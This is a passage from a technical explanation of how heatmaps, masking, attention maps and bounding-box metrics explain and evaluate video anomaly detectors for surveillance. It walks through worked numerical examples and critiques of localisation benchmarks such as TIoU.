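Suppose one feature map responds to upright figures and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to bare ground and has a weight of −0.3. At the man, the first has a value of 4 and the second 0, so the weighted sum is 2. At an empty patch of ground, the values are 0 and 2, so the sum is −0.6. The formula replaces this with 0, so the heatmap marks only the man.

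If the engineer reverses the sign of the score, both weights change sign. The man now gets −2, which becomes 0, and the ground gets 0.6. The reversed heatmap marks the regions that lowered the original score.

In *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply Grad-CAM to a detector that turns each picture into a point. Training pulls the points of normal pictures inside a small sphere and pushes those of a few labelled anomalies outside a larger one with the same centre. The score s is the squared distance from the centre minus a threshold between the two spheres. Grad-CAM on s marks what makes a picture look anomalous, and on −s what makes it look normal. The paper shows example heatmaps for handwritten digits, with 0 as the normal class. The normal examples are closed, regular loops, and many of the high-scoring ones are long strokes that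 resemble a 1. The paper does not measure whether the heatmaps are right or test the method on video.

An engineer could use the reversed map to investigate a missed intruder, since it may show what made the clip look normal. An operator who sees only the ordinary map cannot tell that a large part of the picture lowered the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score before the network converts it into a probability, which avoids one source of saturation. An engineer can do the same with an anomaly score by using its value before the final step maps it to the range from 0 to 1.

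The averaging step can also make Grad-CAM mark regions that the score does not depend on. Suppose a feature map responds equally to the man and to a tree, but the score depends on it only where the man is. The average gradient is a single number for the whole feature map, so Grad-CAM marks both equally.

Selvaraju and colleagues checked how faithful Grad-CAM maps were by comparing them with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put all places in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.254. This was higher than for three older methods (0.168 to 0.220), but low for two maps that are supposed to explain the same score.

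The Grad-CAM paper also describes a photograph of a cat and a dog, altered so that the network was more than 99.99 percent confident that it showed an airliner and gave "tiger cat" a probability of almost zero. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. The paper presents this as robustness, but it also means that a clear heatmap is not evidence of a high score.

Grad-CAM takes little compute, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its maps are coarse. Networks that process a block of frames together often reduce the resolution in time as well as in space. In tests by Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, 2022), the heatmap for a 16-frame clip was a single grid of 4 by 4 cells, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Li and colleagues got only two different maps for 16 frames from a similar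 network. Such a map hardly flickers within a clip, but it can't show in which frame something happened, and it covers every place a running man passed through. If the network processes frames one at a time before combining them, each frame gets its own map, and the maps can differ from frame to frame.

### Occlusion and random masking

Computing a gradient map requires access to the detector's internals and a gradient through every step from the pixels to the score. Masking needs only the input and the output, so it also works on a detector that looks up the nearest stored example or runs a separate object-recognition program.

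Occlusion slides a plain block across the picture and runs the detector at each position:

importance of a patch = score of the original − score with the patch hidden

Sundararajan and colleagues object that masked pictures are unnatural, so the score may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like them. With a one-class detector, the score may rise for the same reason. A grey block over an empty stretch of fence could raise the score from 0.2 to 0.6, while the same block over an intruder could leave it at 0.8, so the map would miss the intruder.

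Filling the masked region with more natural pixels reduces the problem. Uchiyama and colleagues tried random values drawn from a distribution that matches the surrounding pixels. With a fixed camera, an engineer can paste in the same patch from a recent frame in which nothing was happening.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, hides many places at once. It makes thousands of random masks, each of which keeps some parts of the picture and hides the rest, and weights each mask by the score of the picture behind it:

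heatmap at a pixel = sum over masks of (score of masked picture × mask value at the pixel) / (number of masks × average mask value)

The mask value is 1 for pixels the mask keeps and 0 for pixels it hides. The heatmap value at a pixel is roughly the average score of the masked pictures in which that pixel is visible.

This solves the problem of the two men at the fence. If each mask hides each man with probability one half, there are four equally likely cases, and the score is 1 in all but the one where both men are hidden. The average score is 1 when a given man is visible and 0.75 when a given patch of ground is visible, so both men stand out on the map. However, a picture with half its area masked is even less like normal footage than a picture with one block masked, so a one-class detector might give every masked picture a high score, which would leave the map almost flat.

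On video, a block that stays in one place soon loses a moving person. Uchiyama and colleagues make the block follow the movement:

1. They place points 8 pixels apart on the first frame, which gives 196 points on a picture 112 pixels square, and centre a block of 16 by 16 pixels on each.
2. They estimate how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame, known as optical flow, and move each block along with it until the clip ends or the block leaves the picture.
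3. They group each block with the three others whose movement was most similar, so that one mask can hide more of a moving person.
4. They run the network on each masked clip and add up the masks, weighted by the scores, as in RISE.

A faster version skips the repeated runs and estimates each mask's effect by multiplying the gradient at every hidden pixel by the change in that pixel. This brings back the saturation problem. For the man whose gradient is 0, the estimated importance is 0, whereas real masking gives 1.

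RISE needs masks that vary over time to show when something mattered. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 cells to switch on and off, and dividing the clip into four periods raises that to 196, so the map needs more masks to reach the same precision. Using new random masks for each clip also makes the map flicker in ways unrelated to the scene.

Li and colleagues deal with flicker directly in their method, STEP, which searches for the part of a video, up to a set size, that keeps the network's output as high as possible when the rest is blurred. With only the size limit, this search can select scattered fragments that raise the output but mean nothing to a person. In their tests, it also tended to favour the first and last frames. STEP adds a penalty that gathers the kept pixels into compact blobs across space and time. For one of the two networks tested on clips of kitchen actions joined to background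 footage, the brightest frame of the map fell within the action in 47 percent of clips with the penalty and 34 percent without it.

Penalising flicker makes a map smoother and easier to read, but the smoothness comes from the explanation method, not the detector. If a single camera jolt raised the score, a faithful map would change abruptly for a frame or two, and the penalty could suppress that change and hide the cause.

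Uchiyama and colleagues timed several methods on 16-frame clips. SmoothGrad, one of the methods in the table, averages the gradients computed on many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

| Method | Seconds per map |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.021 |
| Moving blocks, gradient shortcut | 0.302 |
| Moving blocks | 0.728 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.256 |
| Fixed blocks | 4.759 |
| STEP | 18.706 |

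At 25 frames a second, 16 frames last 0.64 seconds, so only Grad-CAM and the shortcut could keep up with live video on the equipment used. A system that draws maps only for alerts has more time, although 19 seconds is a long wait for an operator who has to decide whether to send a guard.

### How attention weights arise

A transformer is a network that repeatedly mixes information between the parts of its input. For a picture, the parts are square patches, and a list of numbers represents each one. In every layer, the network computes three vectors from each patch: a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines the attention weight:

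weight of patch j for patch i = exp(query i · key j / √d) / sum over all patches m of exp(query i · key m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each patch add up to 1. The network multiplies each patch's value by its weight and adds the results to get the new information for patch i.

Suppose the scaled matches with the man, the fence and the ground are 2, 1 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so an attention map would show the man brightest. But each patch contributes its weight multiplied by its value. If the man's value is 0.1 and the ground's value is 5, the man contributes 0.067 and the ground contributes 0.45. Later layers may also discard a patch's contribution or use it to lower the score.

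Each layer usually has several sets of weights, called heads. Many networks also have a summary vector that collects information from the patches and feeds the final output. A typical attention map shows the summary vector's weights in the last layer. By then, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a large weight on a patch of ground may reflect information that came from the man.

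Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), traces the weights back to the original patches. It averages the heads and allows for the connection that carries each patch's old contents past the attention step:

layer matrix = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

rollout = last layer matrix × … × second layer matrix × first layer matrix

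A network has two patches, one showing a man and one showing the ground, and two identical layers. In each layer, the man's patch has an attention weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the ground's patch, while the ground's patch has 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on the man's. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives a layer matrix with 0.8 and 0.2 in the man's row and 0.1 and 0.9 in the ground's row. After two layers, the share of the man's patch attributed to its own input is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the share attributed to the ground is 0.34.

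Rollout uses the attention weights but not the value vectors or the score, so its map is the same for the anomaly score and for its negative. The map therefore can't distinguish a patch that made the clip look anomalous from one that made it look normal.

In video, attention can link patches across all frames. A network that cuts frames of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 has 196 patches per frame, or 1,568 in eight frames. Each head in each layer then has about 2.5 million attention weights. Some networks reduce this number by handling time and space in separate steps, in which case rollout must combine both kinds of weights. The map needs no extra runs of the network, which computes the weights anyway, but nothing keeps the weights stable from one clip to the next.

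### The dispute over attention as explanation

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 against treating attention as attribution. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward, so a word can influence the output through that memory as well as through attention. A map of the attention weights alone leaves out the influence through memory.

Jain and Wallace tested the idea on such networks in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. They also shuffled a trained network's attention weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In many cases the output hardly changed. They argued that if very different weights lead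 to the same answer, the original weights can't be said to be the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), mainly to the experiment with replaced weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights chosen separately for each text don't belong to any model that training would produce. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. For a fairer test, they trained whole networks to give the same answers as the original with different attention, which worked better on some datasets than on others. They then passed the weights to a simpler model that handles each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than the substitutes did, which suggests that they carried information about which words mattered. On some datasets, however, a network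 with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned weights, so attention could explain little there.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation must show. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention weights can be informative, but an operator who asks why an alert sounded needs evidence that the score would have been lower without the marked region. Their reply does not establish this for attention maps in general, and the weak correlation between attention weights and the effect of leaving words out is a reason not to assume it. An engineer can test this for a particular detector by masking the patches with the most attention and running the detector again.

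In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues examined a problem that the studies of text had not covered. The attention maps of several large vision transformers contain bright spots, often on plain background such as sky. The patches at these spots had unusually large feature vectors, which held less information about their own part of the picture than those of ordinary patches and more about the picture as a whole. The researchers concluded that the networks reuse uninformative patches as storage. When they trained networks with a few extra vectors for this purpose, called registers, the spots disappeared.

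A fence camera records a lot of sky, wall and bare ground, so attention maps of its video could easily highlight an empty part of the frame. An operator might then look for an intruder there. The network may well use the information it has stored at that patch, but that information can come from anywhere in the picture.

### A heatmap for a text label

Some systems explain an alert with a separate network that had no part in producing the score. Asres, Jiao and Omlin (2026), in *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring*, use CLIP, which turns pictures and sentences into vectors so that a picture and a fitting description get similar ones. Their method is zero-shot, meaning that it needs no training on anomalies. When a detector's score passes the alert threshold, the method runs these steps:

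1. CLIP compares each of 16 frames with a list of labels for kinds of anomaly. A small language model has written five descriptions of each label in advance.
2. The method finds the highest match between any frame and any label, and keeps that frame and that label.
3. It cuts the frame into overlapping windows of 448 by 448 pixels and keeps the window that best matches the label.
4. It runs Grad-ECLIP on that window to produce the heatmap.

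Grad-ECLIP, a relative of Grad-CAM for CLIP, uses gradients of the match score between picture and text to find the patches that contributed most to it. Because its formula includes this score, it avoids rollout's problem of giving the same map for every output. But it normally stretches each map to the full colour range, so even a very poor match can produce a vivid heatmap. Asres and colleagues therefore set values below 0.05 to zero before stretching.

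The method draws one still heatmap per alert, which avoids flicker but doesn't show how the event developed. Computing the map takes about an eighth of a second on a data-centre graphics processor.

If the method chooses the wrong label, its later steps look for the wrong event. For example, if it labels a burglary as fighting, it then looks for the frame, the window and the patches that most resemble fighting. With the version of CLIP that Asres and colleagues used for the heatmaps, the average F1 for choosing the label was 0.683 on XD-Violence, a collection of videos with six kinds of violent event, but only 0.301 on UCF-Crime. The method confused burglary with several other categories, and they suggest dark scenes as the reason.

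The heatmaps were tested on AI-generated still images of people with guns or knives, using a label for holding the relevant weapon. Grad-ECLIP on the whole picture had an average precision of 0.307 for guns and 0.098 for knives. Choosing a window first raised these to 0.569 and 0.589. These figures are averages over several levels of required overlap (IoU) with the true box. With the window, average precision for guns was 0.901 when an IoU of 0.1 counted as a hit, but 0.180 when 0.5 was required, so the heatmap was usually in the right area but its outline was often poor. The test did not include an anomaly detector.

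The detector's score only triggers the method, so the heatmap would be identical if a different detector, or even a random alarm, had flagged the same clip. Asres and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method works with any detector, but for the same reason the heatmap cannot show what a particular detector's score depended on.

In the example of the night with frozen ground, CLIP might choose the label "burglary" and highlight the man at the fence. Painting him out would probably lower the image's match with "burglary", but it barely changes the detector's score. The heatmap therefore correctly explains why the image fits the label, but it is wrong as an explanation of the alarm.

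## Is the highlight in the right place?

An evaluator can compare any box or heatmap with the true location of the event, but only if someone has marked that location on the test videos. UCF-Crime originally came with labels for when each test event happens but not where. Landi, Snoek and Cucchiara (2019), in *Anomaly Locality in Video Surveillance*, drew boxes for 100 of its videos. Liu and Ma (2019) drew boxes for the test set as part of a study of how far detectors rely on the background.

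The true box depends partly on the annotator's rules. Abdulaziz and colleagues drew new boxes for UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and MSAD, which covers 14 kinds of scene. Each box encloses everyone involved in the event and any relevant objects, and the annotators move it only when the event has shifted well beyond it. On UCF-Crime, 21 percent of the frames they annotated have a box larger than half the picture, compared with 6 percent for Liu and Ma's boxes. The same prediction on the same video can therefore get a different score depending on which set of boxes is used.

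### Overlap averaged over frames

The usual measure of location for weakly supervised detectors is called temporal IoU, or TIoU. Despite the name, it is an average of the overlap in single frames:

TIoU = sum of IoU over all annotated anomalous frames / number of those frames

If the boxes around the intruder at the depot have IoUs of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 in four frames, TIoU is their average, 0.3. Frames without an event are left out of the average, so false alarms in them don't lower TIoU. *Learning Where and When* points out that a detector can get a high TIoU even if most of its alarms are false.

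When computing TIoU, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Reasoning Framework for Holistic Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Analysis*, count a frame's IoU only if the box's confidence is at least 0.5, and otherwise count it as 0. If the confidence in the first of the four frames were 0.4, TIoU would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. The term is also used inconsistently, as D'Amicantonio uses "TIoU" for what Abdulaziz and colleagues call mean IoU. For the same detector on the same test set, Abdulaziz and colleagues report a TIoU of 14.6 percent and a mean IoU of 29.9 percent.

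TIoU also rewards boxes of the right size, wherever they are. A box around the whole frame always contains the true box, so its IoU is the share of the frame that the true box covers. If the true boxes fill 70 percent of the frame on average, the whole-frame box gets a TIoU of 70 percent, even though it contains no information about the event.

### Pixels and patches

Research on one-class detectors has mostly used a pixel-level criterion. An anomalous frame counts as detected if the map marks at least 40 percent of the truly anomalous pixels, and a normal frame counts as a false alarm if the map marks any pixel at all. The pixel-level AUC is the area under the curve produced by varying the threshold.

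*Street Scene* describes a simple way to defeat this criterion, which is to mark the entire frame whenever the detector marks at least one pixel. This covers every anomalous pixel in the frame and adds no false alarms, because a normal frame with one marked pixel already counted as a false alarm. The pixel-level AUC then equals the frame-level AUC, which ignores location.

Abdulaziz and colleagues calculate AUC over patches instead. They weaken or suppress the patch scores in frames that the detector considers normal, then pool the patches of all test frames. This AUC can also be high when the detector cannot locate the event within a frame. Suppose 10 percent of frames are anomalous and the event fills a quarter of each. Suppose also that the detector identifies the anomalous frames perfectly but gives every patch in a frame the same score. If each anomalous patch is paired with each normal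 patch, the normal patch comes from a normal frame in about 92 percent of pairs, and the detector ranks these correctly. The remaining pairs are ties, which count as half, so the patch AUC is 0.96.

The problem shows in this detector's average precision, which is only 0.25 because three quarters of the patches it marks are normal. The real detector that Abdulaziz and colleagues tested on UCF-Crime had a patch AUC of 88.5 percent but an average precision of 25.8 percent, which is the better measure of how well it locates anomalies.

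### Regions and tracks

*Street Scene* proposed counting marked regions rather than frames or pixels:

region-based detection rate = true regions detected / all true regions

track-based detection rate = events detected / all events

false positive rate = falsely marked regions / all frames

Under the newer criteria, a true region counts as detected if its intersection over union (IoU) with a marked region is at least 0.1. A marked region whose IoU with every true region is below 0.1 is a false positive, even in a frame that contains a real event. The boxes that follow one event across frames form a track, and the event counts as detected if at least 10 percent of those boxes are detected. In one of the paper's examples, the map marks less than 40 percent of a jaywalker and also marks a patch below a car. The pixel-level criterion counts this as a missed event with no false alarm, while the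 newer criteria count one detection and one false positive, which is closer to what a person would see.

The region-based rate gives more weight to long events. Someone who loiters for 300 frames contributes 300 regions, while a car that makes a U-turn in 20 frames contributes 20. In the *Street Scene* tests, a detector based on optical flow found more events when few false positives were allowed, but one that compared the picture with an empty background found more regions. The background-based detector could detect some of the loiterers, who barely move and stay for a long time. The track-based rate seems better suited to an operator who has to notice each event once.

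*A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the low IoU threshold as an allowance for ambiguity in how people label events. But on footage with large events, it makes the location requirement very easy to meet. A box around the whole frame reaches an IoU of 0.1 whenever the event covers at least a tenth of the picture, which is true of about three quarters of Liu and Ma's boxes on UCF-Crime. Only the false positive rate penalises such a box, because it would be wrong in every normal frame.

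*Street Scene* gets a single figure by averaging the detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 1 per frame. At a rate of 1, the display shows an average of one false box at any moment. No operator could work with that, so the detection rate at false positive rates near 0 matters most in practice.

These criteria need a separate track for each event, which most datasets lacked. *A Background-Agnostic Framework with Adversarial Training for Abnormal Event Detection in Video* (Georgescu, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) provided region and track annotations for ShanghaiTech and for Subway, which shows a station's entrance and exit.

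### How Region-VAD chooses its box

Most weakly supervised detectors that give a location score the whole frame and work out the location separately. Region-VAD, published in November 2026, chooses the location first:

1. It divides the video into segments of 16 frames and shrinks the middle frame of each to 320 by 240 pixels. A frozen network, meaning one that training leaves unchanged, divides this frame into 20 by 15 patches. The network, C-RADIOv4, describes each patch with four sets of features: its own, and three that imitate the features of other image networks (DINOv3, SAM 3 and SigLIP 2).
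2. For each patch and each feature set, it calculates how much the features have changed since the previous segment: change = 1 − cosine of the angle between the old and new feature vectors.
3. It standardises each of the four maps of change by subtracting the map's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes change that the whole frame shares, for example when a lamp comes on. For each patch, it keeps the lowest of the four values.
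4. It smooths the result over time, giving a weight of one half to the current segment and one quarter to each neighbour.
5. It subtracts the frame's average from every patch and finds the rectangle with the largest total. There are 25,200 possible rectangles, and it checks all of them.
6. A small trained network combines the features inside the rectangle into one vector, and an existing weakly supervised detector, UR-DMU, turns the sequence of these vectors into anomaly scores.

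Suppose a man is climbing the depot fence, and one of the patches showing him has standardised changes of 3.0, 2.5, 2.8 and 1.9. The patch gets the lowest of these, 1.9. A patch of leaves with changes of 2.6, 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3 gets −0.3, because one feature set changed strongly there but the others did not. If the man's patch had a value of 0.3 in the previous segment and 1.5 in the next, its smoothed value is 0.3/4 + 1.9/2 + 1.5/4 = 1.4.

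The sums in step 5 determine the size of the rectangle. Suppose a dog is moving near the man and covers two patches worth 1.0 each, with eight still patches worth −0.2 each between them and the man. Extending the rectangle to the dog adds 2.0 and subtracts 1.6, so the rectangle grows to include it. With twelve still patches in between, the extension would lower the total by 0.4, so the rectangle would stay around the man.

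Steps 1 to 5 use no anomaly labels. They produce a box for every segment, including normal ones, so only the score can indicate whether anything is wrong. Because the smoothing uses the next segment, the box arrives 16 frames late, or 0.64 seconds at 25 frames a second.

### Comparing the box with simpler boxes

D'Amicantonio tested four simpler boxes in the same way to find out how much of TIoU comes from putting the box in the right place. The first was the same size as Region-VAD's box but sat at the centre of the frame. The second was a fixed central box of 8 by 8 patches, and the third covered the whole frame. The fourth used Region-VAD's rule for choosing a rectangle, but applied it to pixel differences between successive frames instead of changes in features.

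The table gives TIoU in percent. The UCF-Crime column uses Liu and Ma's boxes. UBnormal is computer-generated surveillance video, and none of the five datasets is thermal.

| Box | UCF-Crime | MSAD | XD-Violence | UBnormal | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-VAD | 45.7 | 41.9 | 52.4 | 44.7 | 11.9 |
| Frame differences | 46.0 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 48.7 | 12.9 |
| Same size, centred | 34.0 | 26.3 | 50.2 | 20.4 | 6.2 |
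| Fixed central box | 30.8 | 22.5 | 26.7 | 21.6 | 5.9 |
| Whole frame | 23.1 | 27.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 3.9 |

On UCF-Crime, Region-VAD scores 11.7 points higher than a centred box of the same size, so its box is usually better placed. But the centred box still scores 34.0 percent, far more than many detectors had achieved. Deep MIL, a version of the detector by Sultani and colleagues, has a published score of 16.8 percent, and VadCLIP, a detector built on CLIP, has one of 22.1 percent, both below the score of the whole-frame box.

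That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detectors. Their figures come from *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Localization with Spatio-Temporal Prompts* (2024), for which Wu, Yang and colleagues had to adapt both detectors to output a location. The adapted Deep MIL had a frame-level AUC of 67.1 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for the ordinary version with the same features. Lin and colleagues also present the formula with the confidence threshold as the one used in earlier work. If so, frames with low confidence counted as 0. Still, nobody had published a comparison with a centred box of matching size, so readers could not tell whether 22 percent was good.

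General-purpose models do not easily produce better boxes than these either. Lin and colleagues asked a vision-language model with no training on anomalies to draw a box around the abnormal activity in UCF-Crime frames. It reached a TIoU of 24.1 percent, or 25.2 percent when the prompt included short descriptions of what might be happening.

On XD-Violence, the whole-frame box gets a TIoU of 69.0 percent and Region-VAD gets 52.4. Many of these videos are films or sports clips in which the camera follows the action, and the true box covers 69 percent of the frame on average. A high TIoU on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find anything. On ShanghaiTech, events cover only 3.9 percent of the frame on average, while Region-VAD's boxes cover 25.1 percent. Even if a box of that size fully contained an event of average size, IoU would be only 0.16. An operator might still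 find such a box useful, since it rules out three quarters of the picture.

TIoU averages slightly misplaced boxes together with complete misses. Region-VAD's box misses the true box entirely in 1.1 to 7.8 percent of frames, depending on the annotations. Such a miss could send an operator to the wrong part of the picture.

### Finding the event by its motion

The frame-difference box needs no neural network or training, and it uses no information about what counts as an anomaly. Yet it does about as well as Region-VAD on UCF-Crime, and better on UBnormal and ShanghaiTech. It does worse on XD-Violence, where camera movement changes pixels across the whole frame.

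A simple rule can do this well because TIoU covers only frames with an event, and in most of these clips the event is where the picture changes most. The rule would fail if a man slowly cut the depot fence next to a bush moving in the wind. D'Amicantonio lists similar weaknesses for Region-VAD: traffic can pull the rectangle away from an event elsewhere, and a slow or stationary anomaly changes the features very little. One rectangle also cannot enclose two distant events without enclosing the space between them.

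Replacing pixel differences with the magnitude of optical flow as the measure of motion lowered TIoU on UCF-Crime to 25.1 percent. Optical flow measures only movement, whereas pixel differences also respond to smoke, flashes and objects that appear or vanish. This may explain part of the drop, but D'Amicantonio did not test it.

The frame-difference box locates events as well as the best published method, but it cannot explain any anomaly detector's score because no detector produces it. Good localisation is therefore weak evidence of why a detector gave its score. The position of Region-VAD's own box is also weak evidence, because the system fixes the box before training its detector and the box would be the same if the detector output random numbers.

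### What a restricted score rules out

Region-VAD's rectangle is a more credible explanation of its score than the frame-difference box, because Region-VAD's detector receives only the features inside the rectangle. In the earlier example, a person-finding program could draw a box around the man while the frozen ground raised the score. Region-VAD's detector would not receive the features of the ground outside the box.

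The restriction does not seem to harm detection. Compared with the same detector using averaged features from the full frame, Region-VAD raised AUC from 85.9 to 88.9 percent on UCF-Crime, from 88.0 to 91.4 on MSAD and from 63.5 to 68.2 on UBnormal. On XD-Violence, average precision over frames, the usual measure for that dataset, rose from 71.4 to 81.5 percent. The gain on ShanghaiTech was 0.2 points, less than the variation between training runs.

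However, the box may account for little of the gain on UCF-Crime, because Region-VAD also uses four feature sets instead of one and learns how to weight the patches. With one feature set averaged over the full frame, AUC was 85.9 percent. It rose to 86.9 with all four sets, 87.3 when they were restricted to the rectangle, and 88.9 with learned weights. The rectangle's 0.4-point gain is about the same as the variation between runs. In a test with a simpler detector and one feature set at a time, averaging inside the rectangle beat averaging over the full frame for only two of the four sets. Placement does make some difference, since a centred box of the same size gave a lower AUC than Region-VAD's rectangle on all five datasets.

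The restriction is also incomplete, as D'Amicantonio acknowledges. C-RADIOv4 is a transformer, so it mixes information between patches before Region-VAD selects any of them. The features of the patch showing the man may already contain information about the frozen ground, a road sign or the type of scene. UR-DMU also combines segments over time, so the score for one moment can depend on features from inside the boxes at other moments. The box itself usually contains some background, which the detector can use directly. The box therefore shows where the detector took its features from, but not necessarily which part of the picture raised the score.

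Wu and colleagues avoid the mixing when they locate an anomaly. Their method, STPrompt, cuts the frame into small windows and runs CLIP on each one separately, so a window's features contain nothing from outside it. STPrompt then maps the anomaly by comparing these features with descriptions of abnormal events and of ordinary background such as sky or wall. But it uses the map only to show where the anomaly is. It calculates the anomaly score from features of the whole frame, with extra weight on moving patches, so the score can depend on areas the map does not highlight.

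A designer could combine the two ideas by cutting out the rectangle and running the network on that piece alone. This would close the gap within each frame, but it would also remove context that the detector may need. If the cut-out showed only a person and not the road, for example, the detector could not tell jaywalking from walking on the pavement.

Abdulaziz and colleagues found that adding localisation made a detector only slightly less dependent on the type of scene. Their detector discards most patches in each frame, with a training term that favours keeping those that move, and combines the rest with a whole-frame detector. On frames with no anomaly, they calculated the AUC for separating one type of scene from the others by anomaly score alone. A value of 0.5 means that the type of scene makes no difference. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.113 for the whole-frame detector and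 0.100 with localisation added. Changing the network that supplied the video features made a larger difference, 0.020.

### Learning a score for each patch

Region-VAD locates anomalies with a fixed rule, whereas the detector in *Learning Where and When* learns to locate them through weakly supervised training. It divides the video into 16-frame segments and each segment into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. One transformer follows each patch through time, another compares the patches within a segment, and a final network gives each patch a score between 0 and 1.

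It is difficult to choose which patches to treat as anomalous during training, because taking the highest-scoring ones wherever they occur can select scattered noise. The researchers assume that real events are continuous, so they choose the run of consecutive segments with the highest total score, then the 2 by 2 block of patches with the highest total in each of those segments. For an anomalous video of 160 segments, this selects 44 patches across 11 segments, and training pushes the scores of those patches towards 1. For a normal video of the same length, training pushes the scores of all 539 patches in the chosen segments towards 0. Once trained, the detector scores every patch without this grouping, so it can mark two separate events at once.

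The detector reached a TIoU of 40.5 percent on UCF-Crime, compared with 32.9 percent for the best alternative the researchers built on the same features. It also scored higher than the centred boxes in D'Amicantonio's tests, though nobody has compared it with a centred box of its own size. Its track-based detection rate was 77.2 percent and its region-based rate was 69.8 percent, but on ShanghaiTech these rates were only 33.3 and 19.2 percent. A single patch covers about 2 percent of the frame, which is roughly the size of the median ShanghaiTech event. If an event of that size lies half in one patch and half in the next, marking both patches gives an IoU of only one half, and marking one gives a third.

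Removing the transformer that compares patches within a segment lowered the track-based rate on UCF-Crime from 77.2 to 58.1 percent. Information from elsewhere in the frame therefore helps the detector score a patch, so a patch may be bright partly because of its surroundings. The detector also has a separate branch that averages features over all 49 patches to score the whole segment. If a system used that branch to raise alerts and the patch scores to draw the heatmap, the scores shown in the heatmap would not contribute to the alert score.

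The paper also introduced tight bounding boxes for the test videos of XD-Violence and UBnormal, drawn on every sixteenth frame of each event. They cover 27,654 frames from 500 XD-Violence videos and 3,388 frames from 158 UBnormal videos. D'Amicantonio evaluated Region-VAD on different annotations of the same videos, so the two sets of results on these datasets are not comparable.

### Linking descriptions to people and objects

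Some systems describe an event in words, which can leave its location unclear. If a caption attributes the event to "an old man in a white shirt" and two men fit that description, the operator cannot tell which man it refers to. *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (Song, Joo and colleagues, 2026) introduces annotations that link each description to one marked person or object.

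A vision-language model first described the video as a whole. Human annotators then marked the perpetrators and the victims or targets separately, and a segmentation model, SAM2, traced each one's outline through the event. Finally, a vision-language model described each one's appearance and movement. For a theft from a cash machine, one description covers the thief and another the stack of banknotes.

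The result is 3,445 descriptions across eight datasets, with 213,082 outlines of perpetrators and 43,336 of victims or targets. The datasets include UCF-Crime, ShanghaiTech and VIEW360+. VIEW360+ contains 1,443 videos from 360-degree cameras and is meant to help people with visual impairments notice threats around them.

Song and colleagues score the outline by IoU and have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge how well the description matches the reference. They combine the two in a harmonic mean:

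combined score = 2 × caption score × IoU / (caption score + IoU)

With a caption score of 80 and an IoU of 20, the combined score is 32, whereas the ordinary average would be 50. A good description of the wrong person therefore gets a low score. Another measure is the number of people or objects a system wrongly names as part of the event.

Existing models did poorly. On UCF-Crime, the best combination, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with SAM2, had an average caption score of 19.1, an average IoU of 27.8 and a combined score of 17.2. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which lies between its two parts, so a value below both averages suggests that Song and colleagues calculated it case by case, and that good captions and good outlines often belonged to different cases. On DoTA, a traffic-accident dataset, another model had an IoU of 42.2 but a caption score of 3.7. On Ped2, Qwen3-VL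 with SAM2 wrongly named an average of 9.5 people or objects per video, apparently because it treated nearly everyone in view as part of the anomaly.

The caption scores partly measure agreement between models, because a vision-language model wrote the reference descriptions and a language model judged the captions. The test also includes no anomaly score from a detector, so it can show that a description fits the right person but not that this person caused an alert.

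The systems located victims much less accurately than perpetrators. Qwen3-VL with SAM2 had an IoU of 37.1 for perpetrators and 8.0 for victims or targets. Song and colleagues attribute this to victims' reactions being subtler and more often hidden from the camera. An operator deciding whether to send an ambulance as well as a guard would need the victim's location most.

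## Does the map reflect what the score depended on?

A map can overlap the true region of an anomaly without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what the score depended on. Tests of faithfulness therefore alter the picture or the network and record how the score or the map changes. Most of these tests come from research on networks that classify photographs, and few researchers have applied them to video anomaly detectors.

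### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published two widely used tests together with RISE, their random masking method. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of the clip from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few percent with neutral values, such as those of a blurred copy, and run the detector again.
3. Continue down the ranking until none of the original picture is left.
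4. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

If the map is faithful, the score falls early in the deletion test and the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test starts from the neutral picture and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a faithful map makes the score rise early and the area is large.

The detector gave the frame from the night of the frozen ground a score of 0.8. Suppose one map ranks the ground highest and the man near the bottom, and another map has the reverse order. The engineer uses an empty summer frame, which scored 0.1, as the neutral picture. The scores in the table are invented.

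| Test and map | 0% of pixels | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ground first | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
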